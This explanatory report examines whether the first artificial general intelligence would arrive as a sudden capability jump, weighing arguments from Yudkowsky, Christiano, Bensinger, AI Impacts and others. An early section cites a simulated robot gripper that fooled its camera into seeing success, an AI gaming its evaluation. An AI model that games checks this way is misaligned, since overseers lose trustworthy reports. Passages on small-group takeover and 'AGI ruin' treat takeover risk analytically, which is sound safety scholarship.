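# Would the first artificial general intelligence be a sudden jump in capability?

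## What the question asks and how a jump is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can. Researchers who expect it disagree about how much more capable the first AGI would be than the systems just before it. People who hold the jump view expect a large increase over the state of the art, meaning the best performance of any system that exists just before the new one. They expect existing AI to be useful but limited until one developer finishes a system that far outperforms all of it. People who hold the gradual view expect the first AGI to look more like the previous year's model with some remaining weaknesses fixed. They may also expect very fast progress, but they think other systems would be nearly as capable as the first AGI.

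Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described versions of both pictures in an interview published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He called the first "brain in a box", a phrase he borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the jump view. In this picture, AI systems spend years doing narrow jobs, such as driving cars or reading medical images, and change the world only a little. Then, within a month or even a day, someone has a single system that roughly matches a person on most mental tasks. In the second picture, "smooth expansion", AI takes over a few more tasks each year while individual systems become broader and more independent. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it may already beat people at most things, and it exists alongside many other advanced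 systems. Garfinkel put the chance of a really large jump below 10%, but said the number was somewhat made up.

If progress is gradual, developers will have weak systems whose failures they can learn from. Garfinkel's example is a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be handling the object. A harmless failure like that can teach engineers what to look for before a system can do damage with the same trick. They could also use nearly general systems to help check the general one. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar point about governments, which would have time to get involved if progress were gradual but little warning if it were sudden.

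A jump would also favour whoever made it. Developers can copy finished software onto many machines at little cost, so one AGI could soon become a very large number. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, points out that the same is true of all software and usually changes little, because each copy replaces a program that was only slightly worse. Copying therefore enlarges whatever lead the software already has. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), Katja Grace of AI Impacts thought that a small group could use AI to take over the world without a step change in the technology, but that this was less likely than with one.

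### Where the line for AGI falls

How big the last step looks depends a good deal on the definition of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several definitions in use. Expert surveys often ask about machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Some forecasters define AGI by large effects on the economy or society rather than by ability.

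Others try to measure cognitive abilities directly. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take a well-educated adult as their standard. They divide cognition into ten abilities, weight them equally, and adapt the tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them.

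The design of this scale makes a jump at the end almost impossible. A system identical to GPT-5 except for a perfect long-term memory would gain ten points and reach 67%. Someone who expects a jump could accept that figure and still think the new memory would transform what the system can accomplish. Hendrycks and colleagues could consistently agree, since they chose equal weights to favour breadth and did not intend the score to forecast automation.

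Researchers also disagree about whether generality comes in degrees. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes it, treats intelligence as continuous and multidimensional, yet it sorts breadth into only two classes, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised that choice and proposed five levels of generality, the highest covering the whole suite of human cognitive tasks. If they are right, "the first AGI" refers to a point on a scale of generality. Progress along that scale could still include a sudden jump, but that claim needs its own argument.

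Proponents of the jump view usually have in mind a more demanding threshold than a test score. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Yudkowsky also works, calls it "STEM-level AGI" in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He defines this as AI with the basic mental machinery for human-level reasoning across the hard sciences. He introduced the term because GPT-4 might already count as AGI on some definitions, and he wanted a threshold it did not meet. He bases the idea on the human brain, which can do astrophysics and category theory even though it evolved under no pressure to do either.

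He gave two examples of abilities he expected people to automate only once they had built such a system, if ever. One is open-heart surgery with a high success rate in an ordinary, messy operating theatre. The other is matching a smart human scientist across all the work of one hard science.

Bensinger distinguishes the machinery from knowledge. A system could have the machinery and still be bad at physics, as many clever people are, because it had never learned any. He also grants that a narrow system could in principle perform his two tasks without the machinery, though he strongly expects general reasoners to get there first. Performance is therefore only indirect evidence of which side of the line a system is on, and two people could agree about every test result but disagree about whether the system is a STEM-level AGI. This makes the line awkward to use in a forecast, but the jump view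 applies most naturally to it, because a mechanism might be missing one year and present the next.

### Counting in years of past progress

"Far above" needs a unit. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what one would expect from extrapolating the past, and sizes it by the years of past progress that the same improvement would have taken:

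$$\text{size of jump in years} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{value expected on trend}}{\text{progress per year on trend}}$$

Suppose the best chess programs have gained 40 rating points a year and the record stands at 2,000. Two years later, the trend gives 2,080. If a new program scores 2,280, it is 200 points above trend, which is a jump of five years at 40 points a year. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2019) first converts the whole gain into years of progress at the old rate, here 280 points or seven years, then subtracts the two years that have passed, which also leaves five. Computer chess actually had a jump of about this size, a bit over five years, in 2007.

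Subtracting the elapsed time means that if a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of expected progress at once, the jump is zero, because the field has only returned to its trend.

Using this unit also takes some judgement about which past years form the trend, what shape the trend has and, most importantly, what to measure. AI Impacts uses only natural measures of things that people want and have worked to improve, because an odd enough measure can make almost anything appear to jump. It counts a jump as large once a single advance amounts to roughly ten years of progress.

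### When the earlier value is zero

The formula fails when a quantity has always been zero, which is the case the jump view describes. Its trend value and yearly progress are then both zero, so the formula divides by zero. AI Impacts gives the example of Xootr scooters. On the first day of production, the number of them in the world went from zero to one, which was more progress than in all previous history, or "infinitely many years" of it.

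As with scooters, if every earlier AI lacks "STEM-level machinery" entirely, the first system to have it is an infinite jump. That would be true whether the system remakes the economy or struggles with school physics. The base rate, or how often technologies in general have jumped, doesn't apply directly either, because AI Impacts counted jumps in progress that was already under way and excluded first appearances.

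AI Impacts discusses first appearances under the name "starting high". New technologies start high on some measures. The first aeroplane flew neither far nor fast, but it was 40 feet wide. People did not care about the width of flying machines, and AI Impacts thinks this is no coincidence, because an important new trait would also move some broader quantity that people had been improving by other means. For example, an AGI able to revolutionise the economy would increase the ability to turn resources into profit, which has a long history and a trend.

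This seems right as a rule for choosing measures, and the formula works if it is applied to broad quantities that were above zero before AGI. It is weaker as an argument against a jump, because it implies that a broad measure would leap if AGI started high and leaves open whether AGI will start high. The further claim that such leaps are unlikely depends on how rarely past inventions produced them, and AI Impacts concedes that it may not have looked properly at very broad measures.

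One possible measure of a jump is economic growth. Garfinkel, in the interview with Lempel and colleagues, reported that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and the leading advocate of the gradual view, thought it really unlikely that growth would suddenly reach 50% or more in a single year. Normal growth was about 3%, and Garfinkel noted that even a leap to 25% would be unprecedented. But growth depends on how widely AI is adopted as well as on what it can do, so a sudden jump in the laboratory could appear in the statistics late and as a gradual rise.

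Results can also change more abruptly than the ability behind them. *ai can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* imagines an AI that gains one IQ point a day. Its ability grows steadily, yet within a fairly short period it goes from sometimes outwitting people to doing so reliably. AI Impacts replies that a sudden rise in what a technology is worth need not make value for money jump. Suppose a gun that fires at just over 500 metres a second were worth a hundred times as much as one that fires at just under. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build it, and buyers would pay accordingly, so the speed of guns might jump while value for money barely moved. This reply assumes that people can foresee the benefit and reach it by spending more, which is less plausible for an AI breakthrough that nobody knows how to make.

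### Jumps, fast progress and takeoff

People use "discontinuity" for at least four kinds of change: a leap from one system to the next, a leap during the training of one system, fast but smooth progress, and progress that takes little calendar time. In this report, "jump" means only a leap from one system to the next.

In a 2018 exchange preserved in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Grace said that by a discontinuity she usually meant one system doing much better than a previous one. She was answering Nate Soares of MIRI, who had complained that people kept misreading his position. His main point was that some new systems would start on much steeper curves, not that systems would leap as they learned. A leap during training mattered to Grace only if it left the finished system far ahead of its predecessor. By this definition, a model that improves by the same small amount every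 day is a jump if its better design means it finishes ten years ahead of the trend. Mastering long division overnight after weeks of failure doesn't make a model a jump if it ends up exactly where everyone expected.

Fast, smooth progress is harder to tell from a jump, because the answer depends on the curve one fits. If a score runs 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in successive years, a straight line from the first value to the fourth predicts about 10.3 for the fifth. The actual score of 16 exceeds that by 2.4 years of progress at the line's rate, which is the size of the jump. There is no jump if one extrapolates the yearly doubling instead, since that predicts 16.

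*continuous takeoff is a bad name* argues that the usual labels, "continuous" and "discontinuous", mislead because progress can come in separate steps on both views. Yudkowsky's view suggests rare, large insights, and Christiano's suggests frequent, small ones. A staircase with equal steps is discontinuous but easy to extrapolate, while a continuous S-shaped curve is hard to extrapolate before it bends. On this account, the dispute is about whether future AI progress will resemble past progress.

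Whether AGI arrives in a jump is a separate question from when it arrives or how many years it takes. A jump could come in 2070 after decades of slow work, and a developer could go smoothly from a mediocre system to AGI in eighteen months, with a slightly better model every few weeks. Garfinkel linked jumps to timing in 2020 when he said that anyone who expected AGI within five, ten or fifteen years had to expect some discontinuity. That follows only if progress would otherwise have kept to its earlier pace, because progress that accelerates year by year can produce AGI just as early without a jump.

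What happens after AGI arrives is a separate question from whether it arrives suddenly. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, names a hypothesis about each, and either could be true without the other. "Sudden emergence" is the hypothesis that AGI appears abruptly, after systems of little consequence. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* describes this as a discontinuity "to (rather than from) AGI". "Explosive aftermath" is the hypothesis that AGI, once it exists, rapidly becomes far more capable. This is a claim about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it, whereas sudden emergence is a claim about what precedes takeoff.

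Bensinger comes close to merging a jump and a fast takeoff. He wrote that STEM-level AGI would probably outperform human intelligence by a wide margin "immediately (or very quickly)". Doing so immediately might be a jump, but a system that took even a short time might have started modestly and had a fast takeoff.

Even "immediately" would not settle whether the first AGI would be a jump, because Bensinger compares AGI with people, while a jump is measured against earlier AI. Abilities develop unevenly. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which may be far better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere. Similarly, the first system to reach human level on its weakest ability could be well above human level on the rest, yet only slightly better than the model it replaced.

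The two camps disagree less about takeoff itself than their reputations suggest. By Bensinger's account, Christiano also expects little time between human-level scientific ability and superintelligence. In 2023 they disagreed about how long it would take to reach that ability, and Bensinger understood Christiano to expect decades between GPT-4 and an AI that could match human scientists.

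## The argument that general intelligence starts a new curve

The jump view rests on a short argument. In numbered steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI progress so far has given machines many separate kinds of cognition, such as playing games, recognising images and writing code.
2. None of the resulting systems has general intelligence.
3. Trends in the separate kinds of cognition therefore do not predict how capable the first general system will be.
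4. The first general system starts a new curve, which either begins high or climbs steeply soon after the system first works.

If all four steps hold, the first AGI would probably be far more capable than the state of the art. Step 3 follows from the first two only if general intelligence is something more than a large enough collection of skills. Even then, step 3 only removes a basis for prediction. The argument also needs step 4, because a new curve can start low and the first general system might perform worse than specialised ones for years.

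### Steeper curves

*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* records a 2018 conversation in which Soares gave a version of step 4. He expected different groups to build AI in different ways, and some of the systems to improve very steeply just as they first came to work. His example was Google's search engine, which improved very fast between "it doesn't work" and "it works at least a little". He thought similarly steep improvement might sometimes take a new AI system past all of human knowledge in an afternoon. He saw a milder case in the game-playing program AlphaZero, which DeepMind had redesigned, not just trained for longer. Soares thought the main disagreement was over whether most of the improvement in early AGI would come from existing systems moving up their curves or from new systems arriving on steeper ones.

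The search engine is a weak example of this. Almost any product improves steeply between not working and working a little, because it starts from nothing. Other search engines already existed, and a half-working Google was presumably worse than they were. Google's early improvement produced a jump only to the extent that it continued past the best rival, and Soares's example doesn't show how far past it went.

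The size of the jump also depends on how often the developer finishes a version. Suppose the best existing AI scores 60 on some scale and gains 10 points a year, while a new design starts at zero and gains 10 points a month. The new design takes the lead in the seventh month. If its developer finishes a version every month, the first version to take the lead scores 70 against about 66, a lead of five months at the old rate of progress. If the developer finishes nothing for a year, the first version scores 120 against 70, a lead of five years, even though the curve is equally steep in both cases. Soares's picture does imply a jump, because an afternoon would leave no time for intermediate versions, but the speed is the part that most needs support.

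### Bensinger's reasons

Bensinger, writing for MIRI in 2023, listed reasons why the first STEM-level AGI would soon surpass human scientists. Several concern the weakness of human brains. He argued that people are nowhere near a ceiling on cognitive ability, and that narrow AI has often passed quickly through the whole human range on a task. Human reasoning is full of biases, and scientists have sometimes taken decades to make technically simple advances. Most people can barely multiply two smallish numbers in their heads, while a machine could in principle hold thousands of mathematical structures in working memory at once and notice connections that no person could. Evolution never selected brains for scientific ability, but engineers can design AI specifically for it.

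His other reasons concern computing power. Unlike a brain, software can use more hardware. Developers also use far more computation to train a system than to run it, so anyone able to train an AGI could run a great deal of it. Bensinger thought the world probably had enough hardware already and lacked only an efficient way to train on it.

He added that any one of these advantages might be enough to put an AGI ahead of people. For AGI to stay at about human level while society adjusted, all of them would have to fail, which he thought would be a strange coincidence.

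This is a good argument that AI would not pause for long at human level, but a jump is measured against earlier AI, which has many of the same advantages over people. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) note in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that GPT-5 is already much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics. A system just short of general intelligence would also run on large amounts of hardware and hold more in working memory than any person. Because running a system takes much less computing power than training it, developers could run many copies, but these would only enlarge an existing lead. Bensinger's reasons support a jump only if one already accepts that the predecessor would lack something essential.

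His more formal version is also compatible with the gradual view. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, he dates the "invention" of STEM-level AGI to the moment a developer correctly recognises that it can build one within a year. He counts a system as "early" if someone builds it within five years of that moment. His premise is that, by default, developers will scale up early systems until they are capable of killing everyone. A modest first system whose successors improved steadily for five years would satisfy this premise.

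### Whether generality is all or nothing

Step 2 assumes that a line separates systems with general intelligence from those without it. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2023 that the line is real and that there is nothing in between. He compared generality with Turing-completeness, a property of some systems of rules for manipulating data. A Turing-complete system can run any program, given enough time and memory, while a system that falls just short cannot, however fast it runs.

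Ruthenis thinks human thought is universal in a similar way. People can form a concept, treat it as a single object and build further concepts from it. For example, they can think of many traders as a market, and of that market as one part of an economy. He thinks that with pen and paper they could model anything in the universe this way, within the limits of their memory and patience. Any mind that has to operate in a world larger than itself would need the same ability, because it cannot know in advance which concepts it will need.

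His evidence is that nothing people have met so far seems beyond their understanding. If minds differed only in degree and speciality, he would expect octopuses, for example, to carry out sequences of actions that worked for reasons no human could follow. In practice, people can usually work out what an animal is doing and why. This is fairly weak evidence. People might well dismiss a pattern they couldn't understand as luck or instinct. Human understanding also took many generations of shared work, so it is partly an achievement of civilisation rather than of the individual brain.

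According to Ruthenis, language models have an enormous stock of ready-made procedures with blanks in them. A model told that a made-up word equals minus one can do algebra with the word, because one of its procedures has a blank for a variable's name. More abstract procedures cover literary styles, kinds of argument and whole fields of study. The model cannot add new procedures itself, since only training does that. If this is right, developers could enlarge the stock for years without bringing the model closer to generality, which would support step 3.

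Critics reply that a yes-or-no property can depend on quantities that grow smoothly. They accept that a system either is or is not universal, but expect it to become universal when the breadth of its learned methods, which has been growing all along, passes some level. A child legally becomes an adult on a particular day but grows no faster that day, whereas a bridge built a metre at a time carries no traffic until it reaches the far bank. Showing that generality is binary therefore does not show whether capability would jump when a system reaches that level.

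Ruthenis thinks there is a threshold for general intelligence. Until a system crosses it, he argues, the system needs outside correction, such as experiments or further training, to cope with anything truly new. After that, it can build on its own concepts without waiting for correction. His critics agree that this would be a new feedback loop, but they point out that others already exist, such as AI helping researchers build better AI. They see no reason why the new one should be much stronger.

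A geometric series shows how a real threshold can come with plenty of warning. Suppose each idea a system has leads on average to $r$ further ideas. One starting idea then yields a total of

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

ideas, as long as $r$ is below 1. The total is 2 when $r$ is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8 and 10 when it is 0.9. At 1 it becomes infinite. The threshold is perfectly sharp, yet systems just below it are already far more productive than their predecessors, and anyone plotting the totals would see them accelerate. A jump would still be possible if one new design took $r$ from 0.5 to 1 in a single step.

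The comparison with Turing-completeness also raises a problem for the jump view. Extremely simple systems can be Turing-complete, including computers with a single instruction and some patterns of cells on a grid. Such a system can in principle compute anything a supercomputer can, but it is useless for practical work. Nearly everything people value in a computer comes from speed, memory and good software, all of which improve gradually. If generality is similar, AI may have become general long ago without anyone noticing. Ruthenis replies that a mind's general machinery has nothing to work on until the mind has learned a large body of concepts, and that otherwise the hand-written AI programs of the last century would have succeeded.

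He does not expect the results to appear at once, either. The general part of a new system might at first have few resources and little influence over what the system does, so a weak AGI would look much like the model before it. He still expects a jump because developers are already training very large models. The first one to become general would have far more computing power than generality requires, and might go from weak to superhuman within a single training run. So even on his view, becoming general produces a large jump only if the system already has computing power to spare.

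### Whether any existing system has crossed the line

Ruthenis suggested giving a model the rules of an unfamiliar board game about as complex as chess and seeing whether it plays as well as an average human beginner. He did not trust the test much and worried that a model might pass by blending games it already knew. Harder tests, such as inventing a new science, would rule that out, but most people would fail them too.

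A benchmark close to his test now exists. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up. It scored 99.9% in a version that let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next, and on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warns that a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI.

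In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither of them defined AGI and that no empirical test for it is generally accepted. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agrees by its own criteria that AGI has arrived, but notes that Astra loses what it learns during a session when the session ends. That would be a serious gap under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires lasting memory.

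Mathematics makes step 2 harder to defend. AGI Society also reports that OpenAI has disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says an unreleased model generated the proof and Astra then formalised and verified it. If these systems can do such work without general intelligence, then original mathematics of the highest order does not require it, and the missing ingredient matters less than proponents of the jump view supposed. If they do have general intelligence, the first AGI has already appeared and can be compared with its predecessors. Proponents can still answer that mathematics is only one of the hard sciences and that Bensinger's threshold concerns all of them. This answer preserves step 2, but it leaves fewer abilities for the final step to add.

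### One algorithm, starting high and uneven skills

AI Impacts examined several more specific reasons to expect a jump. One, the "one algorithm" argument, is that intelligence may be simple enough for researchers to find in one or two steps, and valuable enough that each step would be a large advance. Its supporters point out that evolution found intelligence fairly quickly. Some also suspect that the kinds of thinking a person needs to play Go are nearly all that most intellectual work requires.

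The chance of a jump depends on whether researchers already have the algorithm for general intelligence. If they don't, as the neuroscience-minded AI researcher Steven Byrnes believes, discovering it could cause a jump. If deep learning is the algorithm, most of the remaining work is to run it on enough hardware, which would usually mean gradual progress. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps. Answering this objection would require showing that intelligence is unusually simple even for an invention, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. The first is hard to judge before anyone has the algorithm, so the argument gives only a modest reason to depart from the base rate.

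AI Impacts also considered three reasons why AGI might be especially likely to "start high" on an important measure. AGI is an unusually new kind of thing, so it may open up measures on which nobody has made any progress. A mature AGI would be enormously powerful, so even the crudest one might be impressive. And a half-finished AGI, like half a word processor, may not be useful.

AI Impacts found no evidence that inventions that eventually become very important tend to start with larger jumps. It also pointed to humans as examples of useful but limited general intelligence, since an ideal AGI would be far smarter than any of them. Crude versions of AGI are therefore at least possible, though engineers might not build them first.

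Its main rebuttal is again that an important new ability should move some broader, older measure. Suppose the first AGI can do everything a working chemist does. The amount of chemistry done by fully independent machines would rise from zero. But the total amount of chemistry done includes the output of every human chemist and all the software they use, so it would move only if the AGI were much better or cheaper than chemists using that software. An AGI that merely matched a chemist would be a historic first but hardly a jump in chemistry. The jump view therefore requires the first AGI to outdo chemists who were already working with the best earlier AI.

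The "uneven skills" argument is that the first machine able to take over a whole job will probably be far better than people at some parts of it, so performance on those parts may jump when the machine takes over. AI Impacts replies that the same thing should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are common and large jumps are rare, so the effect must usually be small.

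It also gives reason to doubt that the handover has to happen all at once. Human-driven cars could get better at navigation without self-driving, because drivers already use computers to find the way. But some abilities are hard to transfer to people, and the argument keeps some force for those. For example, a computer that reacts very fast but steers badly cannot give its reaction speed to a human driver who steers well.

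### Whether abilities add up

All of these arguments depend on how separate abilities combine. Suppose a system has ten abilities, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Nine stand at 0.9 and the tenth at 0. A new version then raises the tenth to 0.5 and changes nothing else. If overall capability is the average of the ten, it moves from

$$\frac{9 \times 0.9 + 0}{10} = 0.81 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{9 \times 0.9 + 0.5}{10} = 0.86,$$

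which nobody would call a jump. If it is the product, so that a complete lack of one ability ruins everything, it moves from

$$0.9^9 \times 0 = 0 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.9^9 \times 0.5 \approx 0.19.$$

The same improvement is the beginning of all useful performance under the product rule, but only a minor upgrade under the other. The jump view is most plausible if performance on real tasks is closer to the product. Even then, a jump requires the tenth ability to arrive suddenly. If it grew by 0.1 a year, the product would rise steadily by about 0.04 a year.

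Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI provides real numbers for this comparison. Section 1's totals of 27% and 57% come from ten abilities, each worth up to ten points, and Hendrycks and colleagues scored the two models as follows:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
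| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the definition's website.

Reasoning, vision and hearing all rose from zero and account for 17 of the 30 points gained. OpenAI released other models in between that had some of these abilities, so abilities can go from absent to substantial without one model being far more capable than all earlier ones. However, the scores cover only two models and cannot show how suddenly each ability appeared. They are evidence against using the strict product to measure usefulness. Both models score zero on long-term memory, which makes the product zero, yet people found GPT-4 useful and GPT-5 more so.

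Hendrycks and colleagues also think the average leaves out important information. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and warn that a system with a total score of 90% but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a model must match a well-educated adult across the whole profile to count as AGI, while how to weight and combine the scores remains a matter of choice. The definition thus measures progress by the average, but AGI arrives only when the last ability reaches the human level, even if that ability adds very little to the average.

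Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the totals under a family of rules that run from generous to strict:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score for each of $n$ abilities, and $p$ sets how far strength in one can make up for weakness in another. When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. GPT-5 scores 58%, 16% and 0% on these three means (the 58% differs slightly from the published total). Averaged over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

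Fourati then imagined a successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% on long-term memory. Its ordinary average would be just three points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. Much of that rise comes from how the formula handles zero, rather than from a single missing ability holding back the others. The geometric mean of any set of scores that includes a zero is zero, and Fourati got 16% for GPT-5 by replacing the zero with a tiny constant. On the published scores, raising memory from zero to 1% would already lift the geometric mean to about 39%, and the remaining 29 points would add only about 16 more. Nobody would expect a model to improve that much from being able to remember 1% of what a person can.

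Fourati defends the stricter measure by noting that its 24% for GPT-5 is close to the model's results on a hard test of abstract reasoning, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its score of about 6% on a different test. Two matches on different tests are weak evidence, and neither test measures what happens when a missing ability appears.

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 come closer to doing so. Letting the same model keep its reasoning between requests raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9%, so a lack of one kind of memory had been limiting its performance. The gain was large, but the model already passed most of the test, and the change involved memory within a task rather than learning that lasts for months.

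Khoja and Hiscott examined each of GPT-5's weak points and concluded that ordinary engineering could probably fix all of them except long-term memory. They expected long-term memory to require a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024, and smaller than the invention of the modern language model. Their forecast closely resembles the ten-ability example, in which nine abilities improve steadily and one needs a new idea. How much the new idea would add in practice depends on what is used in its place until then.

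### Who fills the gap in the meantime

AI models usually use their strengths to cover for missing abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". For instance, developers give models very long inputs in place of lasting memory, and let them search for facts they cannot recall reliably. Each workaround reduces how much the missing ability will add when it arrives. But long inputs take a lot of computing power, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, so the gap remains for those tasks.

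People can also supply an ability that an AI lacks. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that AI's impact should have few sharp thresholds because, at any point, people will be doing whatever AI cannot. In the ten-ability example, suppose that a person supplies the tenth ability at a level of 0.8 while the AI has none of it. The product for the two together is about 0.31. When the AI's own ability rises from 0 to 0.5, the AI alone reaches only 0.19, so an employer would do better to keep the person. People will therefore have seen how the AI performs alone for a while before it overtakes the person at the tenth ability.

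Yudkowsky partly agreed. He said something like this was why he expected AI to have little effect on economic output before AGI. Businesses would build industries in which people did most of the work and AI did one thing, take the profits and stop there. He did not think the same effect would smooth the arrival of AGI itself. Weaker AI could help with new things that needed a single superhuman ability, but a project that needed many different superhuman abilities at once would have to wait for a system that had them all, because people could not supply the missing ones. He also thought it naive to expect smooth progress merely because nobody knew the details, since complicated systems often have thresholds.

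Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on where AI without general intelligence would reach its limit. Ngo suggested that such AI would soon be better at science than people at the tenth percentile of human intelligence. Those people also have general intelligence, and their brains are built much like Einstein's, so it would be odd if AI without it could pass them and then stall in the narrow gap below the best scientists. Yudkowsky avoided the problem by guessing that such AI would stall below the tenth percentile, which Ngo called a strong prediction. If OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is correct, either AI without general intelligence can go much further than Yudkowsky guessed, or some general intelligence arrived in systems that developers had improved step by step.

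His point about work beyond human reach still holds, and it limits what Ngo's argument can show. People can remind a model what happened last week and check its experiments, but not as fast as the model thinks, or for thousands of copies at once. An AI that gained a lasting memory might therefore change little in an office where someone already keeps the notes, but a great deal in a project where most of the time went to waiting for that person.

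## Human evolution, the one known case of general intelligence appearing

General intelligence is known to have appeared only once, in the apes that became human. People who expect a sudden jump rely on this case more than on any other, because the biological change looks small and the difference in results is enormous.

The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived about six million years ago, and human brains are now roughly three times the size of a great ape's, as Herrmann, Call and colleagues noted in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). A chimpanzee's brain is about 400 cubic centimetres and has about 28 billion neurons, while a human's is about 1,350 cubic centimetres and has about 86 billion. Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years, so the two lines have been separate for only about 1% of that time. Yet humans have built nuclear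 power stations and flown to the Moon, while chimpanzees have done nothing remotely comparable.

In a 2021 debate with Christiano about AI progress, Yudkowsky explained what he infers from this. Natural selection adds genes slowly, and a chimpanzee carries only genes that helped its ancestors live as chimpanzees do. If humans still gained so many abilities so quickly, a fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like mind must bring many abilities at once. AI developers might come across such an addition too. Since driving is mostly vision and spatial skill, he asked where one could find the primate that drives with only ten times a person's accident rate.

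However, the most capable species just before humans were *Homo erectus* and other extinct relatives, not chimpanzees, and Yudkowsky himself calls *Homo erectus* a slightly worse human. At 20 years a generation, six million years is 300,000 generations, and presumably no child in that time was far more capable than its parents. Since a jump is a large gain in capability from one system to the next, human evolution may not contain one. It shows a steep rise in capability, which would be a jump in AI only if developers covered most of it between one finished system and the next. They might easily do so if size were what mattered, because a developer who makes each model three times as large as the last covers the difference in size between a chimpanzee's brain and a person's in one step.

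### How much size explains

AI Impacts calls this the "brain scaling" argument. If tripling brain size made the difference between foraging and doing physics, a modest increase in hardware might produce a similar jump in AI capability.

Carl Shulman, who has written on AI and its long-run effects, reviewed the animal evidence in a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky. He drew on the work of Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist who counts the neurons in the brains of different species. Brain mass grows with the number of neurons raised to the power of about 1.6 in rodents and about 1.1 in primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons would therefore weigh about 40 times as much, and a primate brain only about 13 times as much. A capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain has more than three times as many neurons in its cerebral cortex as a capybara's 76-gram brain.

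So the primate line had an efficient way of adding neurons long before humans appeared, and the human brain appears to be an enlarged primate brain. Total neuron counts can mislead, however. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, apparently to control the trunk. A person's cerebral cortex has about three times as many neurons as an elephant's.

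Brain size explains much less of the variation among people. Shulman put the correlation between brain volume and cognitive ability at 0.3 to 0.4, so volume accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. He thought some of the remaining genetic differences might affect how long people spend learning, what they pay attention to and how motivated they are to think things through. He leaned towards explaining the biology in AI terms, with brain size corresponding to model size and the other differences to training experience and rewards, but said the evidence did not clearly establish this.

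Even if brain size fully explained human intelligence, that would not imply a sudden jump in AI. AI Impacts points out that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would buy it as early as they could, so they would already be using a great deal of it by the time they reached any given level of ability. Natural selection could not add brain size early in the same way, because a large brain has to be useful enough in every generation to make up for the energy it uses, and the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. More hardware would produce a jump only if something suddenly made it much more useful, such as the discovery of a new algorithm.

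### What natural selection favoured

Paul Christiano accepts that humans became far more capable than chimpanzees over a short stretch of evolution, but denies that we should expect the same of AI. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, which Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he argues that chimpanzees did not evolve under selection for science, technology or passing on knowledge, because these have little to do with their daily problems. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at all three, but natural selection would have done little to favor those changes.

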